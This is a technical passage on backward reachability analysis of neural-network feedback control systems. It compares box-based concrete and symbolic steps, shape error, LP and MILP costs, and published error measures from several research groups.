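Plain interval arithmetic gives loose bounds here partly because the wrapping effect also occurs inside the network. Ignoring ReLUs, suppose one layer computes a + b and a − b from inputs between −1 and 1, and the next adds the two results. The output is 2a, which lies in [−2, 2]. A tool that passes a box from layer to layer gets [−2, 2] for each intermediate value and [−4, 4] for the sum. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) analyses this effect and shows that layer-by-layer interval bounds are suboptimal even for linear transformations. CROWN avoids the loss in this example because it substitutes back to the inputs before it evaluates any range. But BReach-LP passes only a box from one time step to the next, so the same loss occurs between steps.

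Rober and colleagues measured the combined effect on the double integrator above, but with a trained controller. Their network had two layers of five ReLU units and imitated a model predictive controller, which plans a few steps ahead and replans at every step. By the last step, the area error of BReach-LP was 24.5, so the box covered about 25 times the area it needed to. The error includes both the slack from relaxing the network and the wrapping effect, which are hard to separate because each makes the other worse.

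The growth eventually stops because R can't extend beyond the operating region. By then the box may span the whole operating region in some variables, and those variables no longer help to separate it from the starting states. Because of the feedback, tightening one box also helps the steps further back, which start from fewer extra states and relax the network over smaller regions.

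## Why the true backward sets fit boxes badly

Even with no accumulated error, a method that outputs a single box can do no better than the tightest box around the true backward set, whether it takes concrete or symbolic steps. For many systems, most of that box lies outside the true set. Two steps back in the double integrator example, the tightest box has an area of 440, while the true set has an area of 64.

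For a linear loop x' = Mx and a target with half-widths r₁, …, rₙ, the tightest box k steps back has half-widths |M⁻ᵏ| r. The volume of the true set is |det M⁻ᵏ| times the target's. Dividing the volume of the box by the volume of the set gives

shape factor = (product of the entries of |M⁻ᵏ| r) / (|det M⁻ᵏ| · r₁ ⋯ rₙ).

A shape factor of 1 means the true set is a box. This happens only if every row of M⁻ᵏ has a single nonzero entry, so that each state variable depends on only one variable.

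### Shear from coupled variables

The simplest way to lose the box shape is to let a vehicle coast. Its position and velocity follow

x' = x + v, v' = v,

and the target is again [−1, 1]². A state (x₀, v₀) in the target has the k-step predecessor (x₀ − kv₀, v₀). Going back k steps therefore leaves the velocity between −1 and 1 but widens the range of positions to between −(1 + k) and 1 + k. The tightest box has area 4(1 + k). The map only slants the square and does not change its area, so the true set still has area 4 and the shape factor is 1 + k. Ten steps back, the set is a thin diagonal strip that fills one eleventh of its box.

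This system is the double integrator with its control switched off, and concrete steps already return the tightest boxes for it. Suppose a vehicle starts at x = 5 and moves right at a speed of 0.5. Ten steps later it is at x = 10, far from the target. But its starting state lies in the ten-step box, [−11, 11] × [−1, 1], so the safety check is inconclusive. An exact symbolic computation over all ten steps would return the same box, so it would not remove this false alarm.

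A trained controller does not necessarily remove the shear. Where the network's output is constant, for instance because the control has reached its limit, the control only shifts the set, and the slant is the same as for a coasting vehicle. With several coupled pairs, the shape factors of the pairs multiply. The linearised quadrotor of Rober and colleagues is three double integrators, one for each direction in space, and its target has half-width 1 in all six variables. If the control were constant, the shape factor three steps back would be 4 for each pair and 4³ = 64 for the whole state.

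### Stretching by a stable controller

A stabilising controller pulls states together as time runs forwards. The determinant of M is then smaller than 1 in absolute value, so the volume of the backward set grows by a factor of 1/|det M| with every step back. The fit can worsen because this growth is uneven, whereas a box scaled equally in every direction would remain a box. The backward set grows fastest in the direction in which the loop contracts fastest, so it becomes long and thin along that direction. If that direction lies along an axis, a box fits the set well, but if it is tilted, the box has to cover the set's full extent on every axis.

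The controller u = −0.4x − 1.1v for the double integrator has this effect. It gives

M = [[0.8, 0.45], [−0.4, −0.1]] and M⁻¹ = [[−1, −4.5], [4, 8]].

One forward step shrinks states on the line v = −4x/3 to a fifth of their size and states on the line v = −2x/3 to half. Each backward step therefore stretches the true set by factors of 5 and 2 along these lines, and its area grows tenfold. Both sides of the tightest box eventually grow by a factor of 5 per step, so its area grows by a factor of 25. The shape factor is 6.6, 36, 113 and 308 over the first four steps, and eventually grows by a factor of 25/10 = 2.5 per step.

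The controller from the previous section, u = −0.5x − v, contracts at the same average rate in all directions, so its backward sets turn as they grow but do not keep getting thinner. Their shape factor rises and falls between 1 and 7 however far back the analysis goes. Thirteen steps back it is 1.09, so the true set is nearly a box.

### Splitting the excess into two factors

The area of a computed box divided by the area of the true set equals the accumulated factor times the shape factor. The accumulated factor is the computed box's area divided by the tightest box's area, and the shape factor is the tightest box's area divided by the true set's area. For the controller u = −0.5x − v, the determinant of M is 0.25, so the true set's area quadruples with each backward step.

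| Steps back | True area | Shape factor | Accumulated factor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 64 | 6.9 | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| 3 | 256 | 4.5 | 10.2 | 45.7 |
| 4 | 1024 | 1.7 | 107 | 185 |

Two steps back, most of the excess is shape error. A symbolic step would reduce the box's area from 760 to 440, still almost seven times the area of the true set. Four steps back, shape error is the smaller part of the excess, and a symbolic step would remove 99% of the box's area. An analyst therefore cannot judge from the total excess alone whether a symbolic step is worth computing.

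The shape error of one step can also cause accumulated error in the next. This happens when the empty parts of a box have predecessors outside the next tightest box. In the controlled example, the predecessor of the empty corner (2, 5) lies far outside that box, so the next computed box is too large. In the coasting example, the first box has an empty corner at (2, 1), but its predecessor (1, 1) is already inside the tightest box for the second step, so the shape error does not accumulate.

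Badly fitting boxes add further error when the network is relaxed. Rober and colleagues plotted two states in a five-step box from which their constraints allowed a path to the target that left the true backward sets on the way. Exact constraints would rule out such a path, because any run that ends in the target passes through the true sets by definition. The relaxation allows controls that the network would never apply, and the boxes at the intermediate steps include enough space outside the true sets to contain the path. Because of such paths, the error stayed above zero even when the researchers divided the region for the network's relaxation into a 100 by 100 grid.

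### Bends and gaps from ReLU units

The sets so far have all been parallelograms, because the loops were linear. A ReLU network divides the state space into regions and applies a different affine map in each. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, use this to build exact backward sets piece by piece. If the loop is x' = Cx + d on some region and the target is the set of states y with Ay ≤ b, then the predecessors in that region are the states that satisfy

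ACx ≤ b − Ad.

Each piece is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. The backward set is the union of the pieces from all regions, and this union need not be convex.

The true backward set can bend where two linear regions of the controller meet. Take the loop x' = x + ReLU(v), v' = v with the usual square target, [−1, 1]². The loop shears the state space where v is positive and leaves it unchanged elsewhere, so the set one step back is a band with a kink at v = 0. Its area is still 4, but the tightest box around it, [−2, 1] × [−1, 1], has area 6.

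The backward set can also be disconnected. Let x' = x + u in one dimension, with the control u = 2·ReLU(−x) − 2 from a single unit. The closed loop is x' = |x| − 2, which sends x and −x to the same state. The states that enter the target [−0.5, 0.5] in one step form two intervals, [−2.5, −1.5] and [1.5, 2.5]. The state 0 lies between them but goes to −2, outside the target. After k steps there are k + 1 intervals of length 1, and the shortest single interval that contains them has length 4k + 1. As in the shear example, concrete steps return this interval exactly, so a symbolic step would not tighten it.

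Vincent and Schwager use a test that can rule out such gaps. In each region, they compute the determinant of the top-left r × r block of C for every r from 1 to the number of state variables. If, for each r, these determinants are nonzero and have the same sign in all regions, the map is a homeomorphism, meaning that it is continuous, every state has exactly one predecessor, and the inverse is continuous. The predecessors of a connected set are then connected. The bent example passes the test, but the folded loop fails because its slope is 1 on one side of zero and −1 on the other. Several networks that Vincent and Schwager trained without aiming for this property also passed, including a 93,298-region closed-loop model of a taxiing aircraft.

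A network can pass the test and still have non-convex backward sets. One of the networks that passed had learned the dynamics of a van der Pol oscillator, with time reversed so that states inside a curved boundary settle to a fixed point. Vincent and Schwager computed backward sets for up to 30 steps from a small polytope around that point, and the sets approached the curved, non-convex region inside the boundary. The one-step network had 248 affine regions, and the network that applied ten steps at once had 33,946, so the number of possible pieces rises quickly with the horizon.

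The number of polytopes in a set is a poor guide to how well a box fits it, however, because many small polytopes can join into a simple shape. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, computed an exact five-step set for a pendulum model with 12 ReLU units and found that it was a union of 31 polytopes. A set with that many polytopes could be bent or nearly rectangular.

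Researchers disagree about how often irregular sets occur. Albool and Shoukry describe backward sets as often non-convex and disconnected, whereas Akinwande and colleagues call non-convex sets and sets with holes uncommon in practice. Akinwande and colleagues give no count, but their experiments offer indirect evidence. They tested two sampling methods that look for a box inside the backward set of a goal. The method they designed for irregular sets found the larger box in only one of nine cases. This only weakly supports their claim, because the cases came from three systems and a box inside the set can be small for many other reasons.

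### A common tendency, with exceptions

Backward sets often become less rectangular with each step, as Rober and colleagues report for a ground robot with nonlinear dynamics. Shear and unequal contraction are common in controlled vehicles, and both build up over repeated steps. In *DRIP* (2022), Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei also say that boxes often approximate the true sets poorly, and use polytopes instead.

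True backward sets do not always fit boxes badly. With the controller u = −0.5x − v, the sets fit their boxes badly after two steps but almost perfectly after thirteen. Clipping the sets to the operating region can also restore the box shape. If the target surrounds the point to which a stable controller steers, the backward sets eventually cover the whole operating region. The clipped sets then equal that region, so they have no shape error if it is a box, as it usually is.

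The true backward set can be empty, in which case it has no shape to measure. In their shorter paper, Rober and colleagues note that this happens if the controller avoids the obstacle from every state.

### What published error figures count

The error measure of Rober and colleagues compares boxes with boxes, so it leaves out the shape error at the step it measures. Shape error from earlier steps can still enter through the accumulated error. In the table above, the two-step concrete box has an error of 0.73 by this measure, but it is almost 12 times as large as the true set.

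This measure is sensible for comparing concrete and symbolic steps because it isolates the part of the excess that symbolic steps can remove. It is less informative about whether a safety check will succeed. Zhang, Zhang and Xu used exact sets to certify that a double integrator with a trained controller was safe, whereas two box-based methods by Rober and colleagues raised a false alarm on the same system. The test does not show whether the tightest boxes would have been enough to certify safety, since the computed boxes contained accumulated error as well as shape error.

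Everett et al. use a formula that looks the same as Rober et al.'s but divides by the area of the backward set itself, so it includes shape error. By their measure, the two-step error in the table is 10.9 instead of 0.73. Both groups report final-step errors for the double integrator with the same trained controller, but these figures are not comparable. Everett et al. reduced their error by a factor of 371, partly by using polytopes. By Rober et al.'s measure, a polytope smaller than the tightest box would have a negative error.

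For forward sets, Sidrane and Tumova define the error as a ratio, with 1 as the ideal value. Their definition uses the true set, but they cannot compute it, so in the experiments they replace it with the smallest box around 1,000,000 samples. Like Rober and colleagues, they thus leave out the shape error. They sum the box sizes over all time steps before dividing, so the steps with the largest boxes dominate the result.

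Sidrane and Tumova measure size both by volume and by the sum of the half-widths, and the resulting errors can differ widely. For a car model with concrete forward steps, the error was 37.7 by volume and 1.88 by half-widths. Part of the difference comes from dimension, because a box twice as wide as it should be on each of four axes has 16 times the correct volume. The errors also differ for the double integrator, where the concrete boxes over the first four backward steps have an error of 59 by area and 5.8 by half-widths. The sum of half-widths also adds metres to metres per second, so the result depends on the choice of units, while the ratio of volumes does not.

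Akinwande and colleagues report the volumes of their boxes without a reference set for comparison. For an aircraft attitude model with six state variables, their refined method returned a box of volume 125, compared with 373,000 for an earlier method. The two volumes can be compared because both boxes contain the same true set. The refined box is almost 3,000 times smaller in volume, or about 3.8 times smaller per axis on average. Without a reference set, we can't tell how much of it still lies outside the true set.

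A reference box computed from samples can only be too small, because the samples all lie inside the true set, and the reported error is then too large. The problem is worse for slanted sets, because their extreme values lie at sharp corners that few samples hit. If 1,000 random samples fall in the two-step set of the double integrator, the box around them has on average about 92% of the correct area. The concrete box would then appear to have an error of about 0.87 instead of the correct 0.73.

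Backward sets are harder to sample than forward ones because most states in the operating region do not lead to the target, whereas every run from the starting states ends in the forward set. For their nonlinear robot, Rober and colleagues drew 50,000 states uniformly and kept those whose simulated runs reached the target. This can work in two dimensions, but in six, a set that spans a tenth of the operating region on each axis fills at most a millionth of it, and 50,000 samples would probably all miss. Using BURNS, which samples the whole operating region, Akinwande and colleagues had trouble finding points in the attitude model's backward set even with up to 50 million samples.

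## What a symbolic step computes and what it can restore

In the double integrator example, the second concrete step reached a velocity of 19 instead of 11 because its constraints ended at the one-step box and so could not exclude the state (2, 5), from which the system misses the target. A symbolic step extends the constraints all the way to the target.

### The chain of constraints

Let sⱼ be the state of the system j steps before it enters the target T, so that s₀ is in T. To compute the box k steps back, a symbolic step considers every sequence of states with

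sₖ → sₖ₋₁ → … → s₁ → s₀, s₀ ∈ T.

An arrow means that the constraints on the dynamics and the network allow the state on the right to follow the state on the left. The solver minimises and maximises each of the n entries of sₖ, so it solves 2n problems, as many as in the second pass of a concrete step. The intermediate states are variables in every problem, and only the result for sₖ becomes a box.

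For linear dynamics with a relaxed network, Rober and colleagues use constraints of this form for each arrow:

sⱼ₋₁ = Asⱼ + Buⱼ + c, πⱼ^L(sⱼ) ≤ uⱼ ≤ πⱼ^U(sⱼ), sⱼ ∈ Rⱼ.

Each time step has its own control uⱼ and its own bounds on the network, which hold on a region Rⱼ. If a disturbance such as wind acts on the system, each time step also needs its own disturbance variable, as in the two-step problem that Akinwande and colleagues set up for nonlinear dynamics. If the network is encoded exactly, each time step adds another full set of 0–1 variables, which is why symbolic steps that cover many time steps can take so long to solve.

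If a tool already has a valid box S for m steps back, the chain can end at S instead of at the target T, with the condition sₘ ∈ S replacing the part of the chain from sₘ to T. The symbolic depth is then k − m. A step of depth 1 is an ordinary concrete step.

The regions Rⱼ are harder to get in backward analysis than in forward analysis. A forward symbolic step starts from a known set, so Rober and How can treat several time steps as one long computation on that set, without boxes for the times in between. A backward step has to find the set of starting states, so the tool must take its regions from the control limits, the operating region or boxes it has already computed. Akinwande and colleagues suggest running the concrete steps first and using their boxes as regions for the symbolic problem.

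### Why the symbolic box is never looser

Let C₀ = T, and let C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ be the boxes from repeated concrete steps. Suppose that each arrow of the chain stands for exactly the same constraints as the corresponding concrete step, and let sₖ, …, s₁, s₀ be any sequence that satisfies the chain. Since s₀ is in T, s₁ satisfies the constraints of the first concrete step and therefore lies in C₁. Then s₂ has a permitted successor in C₁, so it satisfies the constraints of the second concrete step and lies in C₂. Repeating this argument shows that sₖ lies in Cₖ. The concrete box Cₖ therefore contains every state that the symbolic problem permits, so the symbolic box can't extend beyond it.

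The symbolic box still contains the true set Bₖ, because a real run into the target satisfies the constraints at every step. A symbolic step can sometimes prove that Bₖ is empty when concrete steps can't, since it permits fewer states.

If the constraints describe the network and the dynamics exactly, only real runs satisfy the chain, so the minima and maxima are the true extremes. A symbolic step from the target then returns the tightest box at any depth. On the double integrator, this step would reduce the half-widths of the four-step box from (154, 307) to (26, 17).

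The proof assumes that the solver finds the exact optimum. If a time limit stops a MILP solver early, its proven bound may be loose. Symbolic problems are larger, so they are more likely to reach the limit. Akinwande and colleagues saw this in tests with five symbolic steps and a limit of 900 seconds per problem, where an earlier MILP method frequently ran out of time and produced looser boxes as a result.

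Both the concrete and the symbolic box contain the true set, so their intersection does too. The tool computes this intersection by keeping, for each variable, the larger of the two lower bounds and the smaller of the two upper bounds. The result is at least as tight as either box, even if the solver stopped early. In their shorter paper, Rober and colleagues get the same guarantee for LPs by adding the constraint sₖ ∈ Cₖ to the symbolic problem.

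### From 19 to 11

For two steps of the double integrator with the controller u = −0.5x − v and an exact network, the chain is

x₁ = 0.75x₂ + 0.5v₂, v₁ = −0.5x₂,

x₀ = 0.75x₁ + 0.5v₁, v₀ = −0.5x₁,

−1 ≤ x₀ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ v₀ ≤ 1.

The second concrete step has only the first line, together with the sides of the one-step box, −2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and −5 ≤ v₁ ≤ 5. It finds its largest v₂ in the transition (−10, 19) → (2, 5). The second line of the chain continues this run to (4, −1), and x₀ = 4 violates the limit x₀ ≤ 1. The symbolic problem therefore does not permit (−10, 19). The largest v₂ that it does permit comes from the run

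(−10, 11) → (−2, 5) → (1, 1).

This run also passes through the extreme velocity v₁ = 5, but at x₁ = −2, the only position where a state with that velocity leads to the target. The equations of the chain give v₂ = 6x₀ + 5v₀, so an LP solver can prove that 11 is the maximum by adding six times x₀ ≤ 1 to five times v₀ ≤ 1.

If the chain ends at an earlier box instead of the target, some of the error returns. Suppose a tool is limited to a symbolic depth of 2 and needs the three-step box, whose tightest half-widths are (22, 13). A symbolic step of depth 2 from the one-step box gives (38, 37), which is tighter than the (38, 77) from concrete steps but still includes (2, 5) among the states to be reached. The tool could instead compute the two-step box symbolically from the target, which gives (10, 11), and then take one concrete step to get (22, 53).

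Neither of these boxes contains the other, and their intersection, (22, 37), is tighter than both. So the proof does not show which of two symbolic computations is tighter if they start from different boxes. Sidrane and Tumova similarly note that in forward analysis, long symbolic computations generally give tighter sets, but a shorter one can do better if it starts from a tighter set.

### The one-shot theorem

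Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022), in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, studied when such a guarantee holds in the forward direction. They compare recursive analysis, which encloses the state at every time step, with one-shot analysis, which treats all the steps as one long network. These are the forward counterparts of concrete and symbolic steps. One-shot analysis takes more computation and describes exactly how the steps connect, so you might expect it always to be tighter.

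One-shot boxes are not always tighter than recursive ones. One experiment used a ReLU network that approximates the Rayleigh–Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear system with two state variables. The one-shot boxes were tighter when the network's bounds came from the kind of substitution that CROWN uses, from the output back to the input. They were looser than the recursive boxes when the bounds came from a related method that carries linear bounds from the input towards the output.

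Their theorem gives conditions under which the one-shot set always lies inside the recursive set. The method must compute each bound by minimising a linear objective under constraints that relate each network node to its inputs. These constraints must be separable, meaning that constraints for different nodes share no auxiliary variables. For example, the 0–1 variable that records whether one ReLU unit is on may not appear in the constraints for another unit. Both analyses must also use the same fixed directions for the sides of their sets, which for boxes are the coordinate axes.

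MILP encodings of ReLU networks and the usual LP relaxations meet these conditions. CROWN also meets them, because its bounds are the exact solutions of an LP built from its upper and lower lines. Chen and colleagues could not identify an optimisation problem of this form for the input-to-output method.

The proof rewrites the recursive analysis as a single large problem. Because a separate optimisation produced each side of the intermediate box, the recursive analysis allows intermediate states whose coordinates each come from a different run, whereas the one-shot analysis requires the whole state to come from one run. Every one-shot solution is also a recursive solution, with the same run used for every side, but a recursive solution need not be a one-shot solution. The recursive analysis therefore minimises over a larger set, and its bound is the same or looser.

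The state (2, 5) shows the difference in the backward direction. The target state (1, −1) has a predecessor with position 2, and the target state (1, 1) has one with velocity 5. The one-step box combines these two values, although no single run into the target passes through both. The backward proof above also needs separability, because it checks one arrow of the chain at a time. The LP and MILP constraints of Rober and colleagues are separable.

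Chen and colleagues also show that the gap depends on the shape of the intermediate sets. For the oscillator, the gap shrank when they described each set with eight sides instead of four, because the extra sides can cut off corners that no run reaches.

They saw the largest difference on a cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole, with four state variables and a network of two layers of 100 units. With an LP relaxation, the recursive boxes quickly became too loose over eight steps, while the one-shot boxes remained informative for 30. In a second cart-pole experiment, with a different model, disturbances and CROWN-style bounds, the one-shot boxes were again tighter. That experiment stopped after three steps because both kinds of box became too loose beyond that. The models differ too much for a direct comparison, but the second result suggests that unrolling the steps helps little when the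 relaxations are loose enough.

### Slack inside each arrow

The no-loss proof compares concrete and symbolic steps that use the same constraints. If those constraints are loose, the symbolic step's result is loose too. In the scalar system x' = x − 0.5·ReLU(x), with target [−1, 1], the true backward sets are [−1, 2] and [−1, 4]. If the analyst knows only that the control lies in [−10, 0], two concrete LP steps return [−1, 2.69] and [−1, 5.88]. A symbolic step with the same linear bounds on the network also returns [−1, 5.88]. The constraints allow every state in [−1, 2.69] to reach the target, so requiring the full two-step path to end there excludes no additional states.

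A tool can reduce this slack by computing new lines for the network. The old lines had to hold on the regions from the control limits, which extended up to 11 and 12.69. Real runs into the target stay inside the concrete boxes, so the tool can safely relax the network over [−1, 2.69] and [−1, 5.88] instead. The new lines lower the upper end of the symbolic box from 5.88 to 4.50.

The chain must now include the condition sⱼ ∈ Cⱼ, because the new lines may be invalid outside the box. Intersecting the result with the old box is also wise, because a smaller region can make CROWN choose a different lower line for a ReLU unit, and that line may be looser than the old one at some states. If it is, the no-loss proof no longer applies.

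The choice of region can greatly affect the result even when every step is symbolic. For their aircraft attitude model, Akinwande and colleagues computed symbolic boxes over five steps, with and without repeatedly shrinking the region on which they bound the dynamics. The volume was 125 with shrinking and about 25,700 without it, so shrinking made the box about 2.4 times narrower on each axis, on average. For the smallest of the three controllers they tested, all the problems in the run without shrinking took a total of 78 seconds. None of them can have hit the 900-second limit, so early stopping does not explain the difference.

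### Three algorithms on a trained controller

Rober and colleagues measured how much tightness symbolic steps restore for linear dynamics. They compared BReach-LP, which takes only concrete steps, with two algorithms that also use symbolic steps.

ReBReach-LP first runs BReach-LP over the whole horizon and stores the boxes, along with new CROWN linear bounds for the network on each box. It then returns to every step except the first, relaxes the network over that step's concrete box, and solves new LPs that include the full chain of steps to the target. For a horizon of τ steps, it solves 2n(2τ − 1) LPs, compared with 2nτ for BReach-LP, not counting the first pass with the control limits or any splitting of the regions.

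HyBReach-LP needs only one round. At each new step, it relaxes the network over the region obtained from the control limits and immediately solves LPs with the full chain. It then computes new lines over the finished box for use in later chains. Rober and colleagues describe this multi-step computation as purely symbolic. The name HyBReach-LP refers to a hybrid of the two older algorithms, not to alternating concrete and symbolic steps.

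They tested all three on the double integrator with the trained controller described earlier. The table gives the area error at the last step of the horizon.

| Algorithm | Final error | Original runtime (s) | Faster version (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP | 24.5 | 1.540 | 0.855 |
| HyBReach-LP | 4.68 | 2.243 | 0.838 |
| ReBReach-LP | 2.97 | 3.410 | 1.425 |

HyBReach-LP reduced the error by 81% and ReBReach-LP by 88%, but the final box of ReBReach-LP was still about four times as large as the tightest box. Rober and colleagues' shorter paper reports errors of 21.96 for BReach-LP and 2.74 for ReBReach-LP on the same system, also a reduction of 88%.

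These figures do not isolate the effect of the chain, because both symbolic algorithms also relax the network over smaller regions. The comparison between BReach-LP and HyBReach-LP comes closest to isolating it. Both relax the network at the current step over a region derived from the control limits, so most of the improvement probably comes from the chain and the tighter boxes it produces. ReBReach-LP relaxes the network at the current step over the smaller concrete box, which may explain why its error is even lower.

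Smaller regions also help without a chain. In DRIP, Everett and colleagues applied repeated relaxation to concrete boxes for the same controller. Five rounds per step tightened the boxes substantially, but further rounds brought no improvement. With polytopes instead of boxes, five rounds made the first three sets nearly exact. This suggests that much of the remaining error came from passing boxes between steps, which a chain avoids.

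The faster version in the table skips LPs that cannot change the box and reduces setup work by solving many similar LPs as one parametrised problem. With these changes, the runtimes of BReach-LP and HyBReach-LP differ by less than the variation between runs. The chain adds little runtime here because CROWN replaces the network with two affine bounds before the tool builds the LP. Each extra time step adds two state variables and one control variable, however many units the network has. In a MILP that encodes the network exactly, the number of variables added per step depends on the number of units.

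### A path the real network would not take

Finer relaxations reduce the error of HyBReach-LP, but even a 100 by 100 grid did not remove it, because HyBReach-LP divides only the region for the step it is computing. The grid makes that step nearly exact. For each later step on the way to the target, HyBReach-LP still uses one pair of bounds on the network over the whole box, so those steps stay loose.

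The two-unit network for u = −0.5x − v is small enough to follow this in numbers. Suppose the arrow from s₂ to s₁ is exact, as it would be with an infinitely fine grid. The arrow from s₁ to s₀ uses CROWN's lines over the one-step box, whose half-widths are (2, 5). With w = −0.5x₁ − v₁, these lines are

1.5w − 3 ≤ u₁ ≤ 1.5w + 3.

The symbolic LP now permits the path

(−10, 13) → (−1, 5) → (1, −1).

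At (−1, 5), the real network outputs −4.5, which takes the system to (1.75, 0.5), outside the target. The lines also allow a control of −6, which takes the system to the corner (1, −1) of the target. The symbolic box therefore reaches a velocity of 13. This is much better than the 19 from concrete steps, but refining the grid for s₂ will not bring it down to 11. The area error is 0.18, compared with 0.73 for the concrete box.

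A tighter set could exclude this path, because the state (−1, 5) lies in the one-step box but outside the true one-step set. Rober and colleagues found false paths for the trained controller and likewise concluded from them that their methods need shapes that fit the true sets better than boxes do.

Tighter bounds on the later arrows would also work, but they require much more computation. If a tool split each of four later boxes into 100 cells, a path could follow any of up to 100⁴ = 100 million combinations of cells. Encoding the network exactly at every step removes all the false controls without splitting, but the tool then has to solve a MILP with 0–1 variables for the ReLU units at each time step.

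## What symbolic steps cost and how solvers reduce it

A symbolic problem grows with every time step it covers. The added solve time depends on whether the problem is an LP or a MILP.

### How the problem grows with depth

In an LP, each time step adds a copy of the linear constraints. With n state variables and m controls, a copy has n + m variables, n equations for the dynamics, 2m inequalities for the bounds on the network and up to 2n limits from the region. For the quadrotor, with six state variables and three controls, a ten-step problem has 96 variables, which is small for an LP solver. If a tool computes a box at every time step by taking a symbolic step from the target, the total work grows faster than the horizon. Ten such boxes need 55 copies of the constraints, while ten concrete steps need 10.

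Each time step also adds 0–1 variables to a MILP, one for every ReLU unit whose input can have either sign and more for the pieces of the bounds on the dynamics. A controller with 300 such units adds 1,500 variables over five steps. The exact backward sets that Zhang and colleagues compute also gain at least one 0–1 variable per ReLU unit at each time step. The size of the problem is therefore proportional to the number of steps, but the number of possible on-off patterns doubles with each 0–1 variable.

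MILP solvers search these patterns by branch-and-bound. The solver first lets every 0–1 variable take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an LP. If the LP's solution gives one of these variables a fractional value, the solver fixes that variable to 0 in one branch and to 1 in another, and solves an LP for each. It discards a branch that has no solution, or whose bound is no better than a solution it has already found.

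The scalar system x' = x − 0.5·ReLU(x) has one unit, so a problem over two backward steps contains two copies of it. With the loose control limits from the previous section, the first LP gives a maximum starting state of 5.88. Fixing the earlier copy on lowers this to 5.38, and fixing both copies on gives 4, which is a real solution. With the earlier copy on and the later one off, the maximum is 0. With the earlier copy off, the starting state can't be positive, so the solver discards that branch without branching on the later copy. These five LPs prove that 4 is the maximum. In the worst case, a solver can discard almost nothing early, and the number of LPs grows exponentially with the depth.

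Sidrane and colleagues measured how much time symbolic steps add in forward reachability, using a pendulum whose controller had two layers of 50 units. Twenty-five concrete steps took less than 4 minutes. When they replaced three of them with symbolic steps, two of depth 10 and one of depth 5, the total rose to just under 12 minutes.

The number of 0–1 variables alone is a poor guide to solving time. In *Polyhedral Enclosures*, Akinwande and colleagues ran two forward tools on TORA, a model of a cart stabilised by a rotating mass. With the standard controller of three 100-unit layers, 20 concrete steps took 562 seconds in one tool and 984 in the other. With a newly trained controller of the same architecture, both tools took about 2 seconds. The researchers suggest that the new network is better conditioned.

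Solve time also depends on how early the solver can discard branches. Akinwande and colleagues added 100 constraints that tighten the LP relaxation of the network, which reduced the time for the standard TORA controller from 520 to 305 seconds. On a car model, however, the same change raised the time from 1,949 to 2,285 seconds, presumably because solving larger LPs added more time than the shorter search saved.

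Because of these costs, OVERT and the method of Rober and colleagues take symbolic steps only at intervals, and Sidrane and Tumova use an algorithm to determine when to take them.

### Asking only whether the target can be reached

A safety check at step k does not need a box. It only needs to establish whether any run leads from the initial set X₀ to the target T in k steps. A feasibility query puts both conditions into one problem,

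sₖ ∈ X₀, sₖ → sₖ₋₁ → … → s₀, s₀ ∈ T,

and asks the solver for any solution at all. If there is none, the system is safe at that step. The query fixes both ends of the run, so forward and backward analysis pose the same question and differ only in the regions on which they relax the dynamics.

Sidrane and colleagues compared the two approaches on T3, their largest TORA problem. T3 uses the 300-unit controller over 15 time steps and requires the cart to stay within 2 units of the origin. Computing the reachable sets took a little over 18 hours, while the feasibility queries took less than 9 minutes.

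Only a small part of the difference comes from the number of problems, which is one for a query and eight for a box over four state variables. According to the published algorithms, the run with the queries also computed a concrete box at every time step, all within its 9 minutes. Most of the 18 hours therefore probably went into the three symbolic boxes of depth 5. Those boxes required 24 optimisation problems, which would average about 45 minutes each. The queries reached a greater depth, 15.

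Optimisation is harder than answering a query because the solver has to prove that no permitted state lies beyond the best one it has found. Close to the optimum, many on-off patterns can give almost the same value, so the solver has to examine them all. A query ends when the solver finds one solution or rules out every branch, and the condition on the final state helps it rule out branches. Sidrane and colleagues also suspect that the controller's wide layers make optimising over the state variables especially slow.

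The saving depends on the problem. In T3 the cart starts between 0.6 and 0.7, well inside its limits of −2 and 2, so many branches may have been easy to rule out. On a pendulum with a smaller controller, the queries took 77 seconds and computing the reachable sets took 99 seconds.

A query can also prove more than a box, because it has no shape error at the last step. For the coasting vehicle from earlier, even an exact symbolic box over ten steps raises a false alarm, but the query has no solution because the vehicle ends up outside the target.

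A query doesn't produce a box that the analyst can reuse. Checking another set of starting states against an existing box takes almost no computation, while queries require a new search. A box can also serve as the starting point for later steps, which keeps the depth small over a long horizon. Sidrane and colleagues' queries still use concrete boxes as the regions over which they bound the dynamics. If a query has a solution, the run may exist only in the relaxed system, so the analyst has to simulate the real system from the same starting state.

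### OvertPoly: smaller MILPs

OvertPoly, the algorithm in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, still computes boxes with a MILP but builds a smaller one. Its enclosures bound a term such as v·cos θ at grid points. OvertPoly finds these bounds by multiplying the extreme values of the two factors in each grid cell. If v lies between 1 and 2 and cos θ between 0.5 and 1, the product lies between 0.5 and 2. OvertPoly then assigns each grid point the weakest bounds from the cells that meet there.

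These bounds can be loose. At v = 1 and cos θ = 0.5, the product is exactly 0.5, but the rule allows any value up to 2. For products, OvertPoly can instead use McCormick envelopes, which are standard linear bounds that are exact at the corners of the cell. In a test over five time steps of the car model, the envelopes reduced the volume of the final box by 56% and increased the computation time from 20 to 24 seconds.

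OvertPoly then divides the grid into simplices, which are triangles if the grid has two dimensions. Any point in a triangle is a weighted average of its corners. The MILP requires the value of the term to lie between the same weighted averages of the corners' lower and upper bounds. One 0–1 variable per triangle selects the triangle that contains the state. Another encoding numbers the triangles in binary, so 1,000 triangles need 10 variables. This encoding reduced the time from 520 to 354 seconds on TORA and from 1,949 to 1,634 seconds on the car.

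OvertPoly also leaves out equations that cannot affect the answer. In a cruise-control problem, a car with a neural network controller follows another car that brakes. The state consists of both cars' positions, speeds and accelerations. The lead car's future position does not depend on the follower, so bounding it requires no copy of the network. OvertPoly records such dependencies in a graph and, when it bounds a variable, includes only the equations that affect that variable. This cut the time for the cruise-control problem from 186 to 12 seconds.

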